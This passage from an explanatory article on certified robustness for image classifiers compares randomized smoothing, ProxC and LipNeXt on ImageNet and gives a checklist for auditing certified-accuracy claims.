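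The table compares these methods on ImageNet at radius 0.14, using figures that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured or quoted. The first two rows use a noise-trained ResNet-50.

| Method | Guarantee | Network passes per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | Each image, with a small error probability | 2,000 | 56.1% |
| ProxC alone | At most 5% false approvals on average | 51 | 48.5% |
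| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | Each image, with no error probability | 1 | 41.2% |

ProxC needs 50 of its 51 passes to choose the class. With the fallback, it needs 829 passes on average. The networks differ, so the accuracies are only a rough comparison, but they show that a deterministic guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Denoised smoothing certifies far more images at larger radii. Carlini and colleagues, for example, reached 71.1% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt is more attractive when every live answer needs a certificate within a fraction of a second and a small radius and lower accuracy are acceptable.

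### A checklist for a certified-accuracy claim

- **Formula:** Recompute some radii from the vote counts, σ, $n$ and α. No radius may exceed the sampling ceiling.
- **Denominator:** Count every noisy copy, including those the system discarded.
- **Samples:** Check that the votes used to certify the class are separate from those used to choose it, and that nobody kept the best of several runs.
- **Noise:** Confirm that σ and the radius use the same pixel scale, that σ does not vary with the input without a proof that allows it, and that a live system draws fresh noise.
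- **Rounding:** If the claim has to hold as a proof, ask whether the noise sampler is exact at limited precision.
- **Norm:** Convert the attacker's budget to an ℓ2 norm for the actual image size and compare it with the radius.
- **Guarantee:** Find out whether it holds for each image or only on average, and whether it describes the deployed system or an approximation of it.
- **Accuracy:** Ask for clean accuracy and the abstention rate at the same σ.
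- **Attack:** Attack the system inside its claimed radii. A confirmed change of answer on more than a share α of images points to a mistake.
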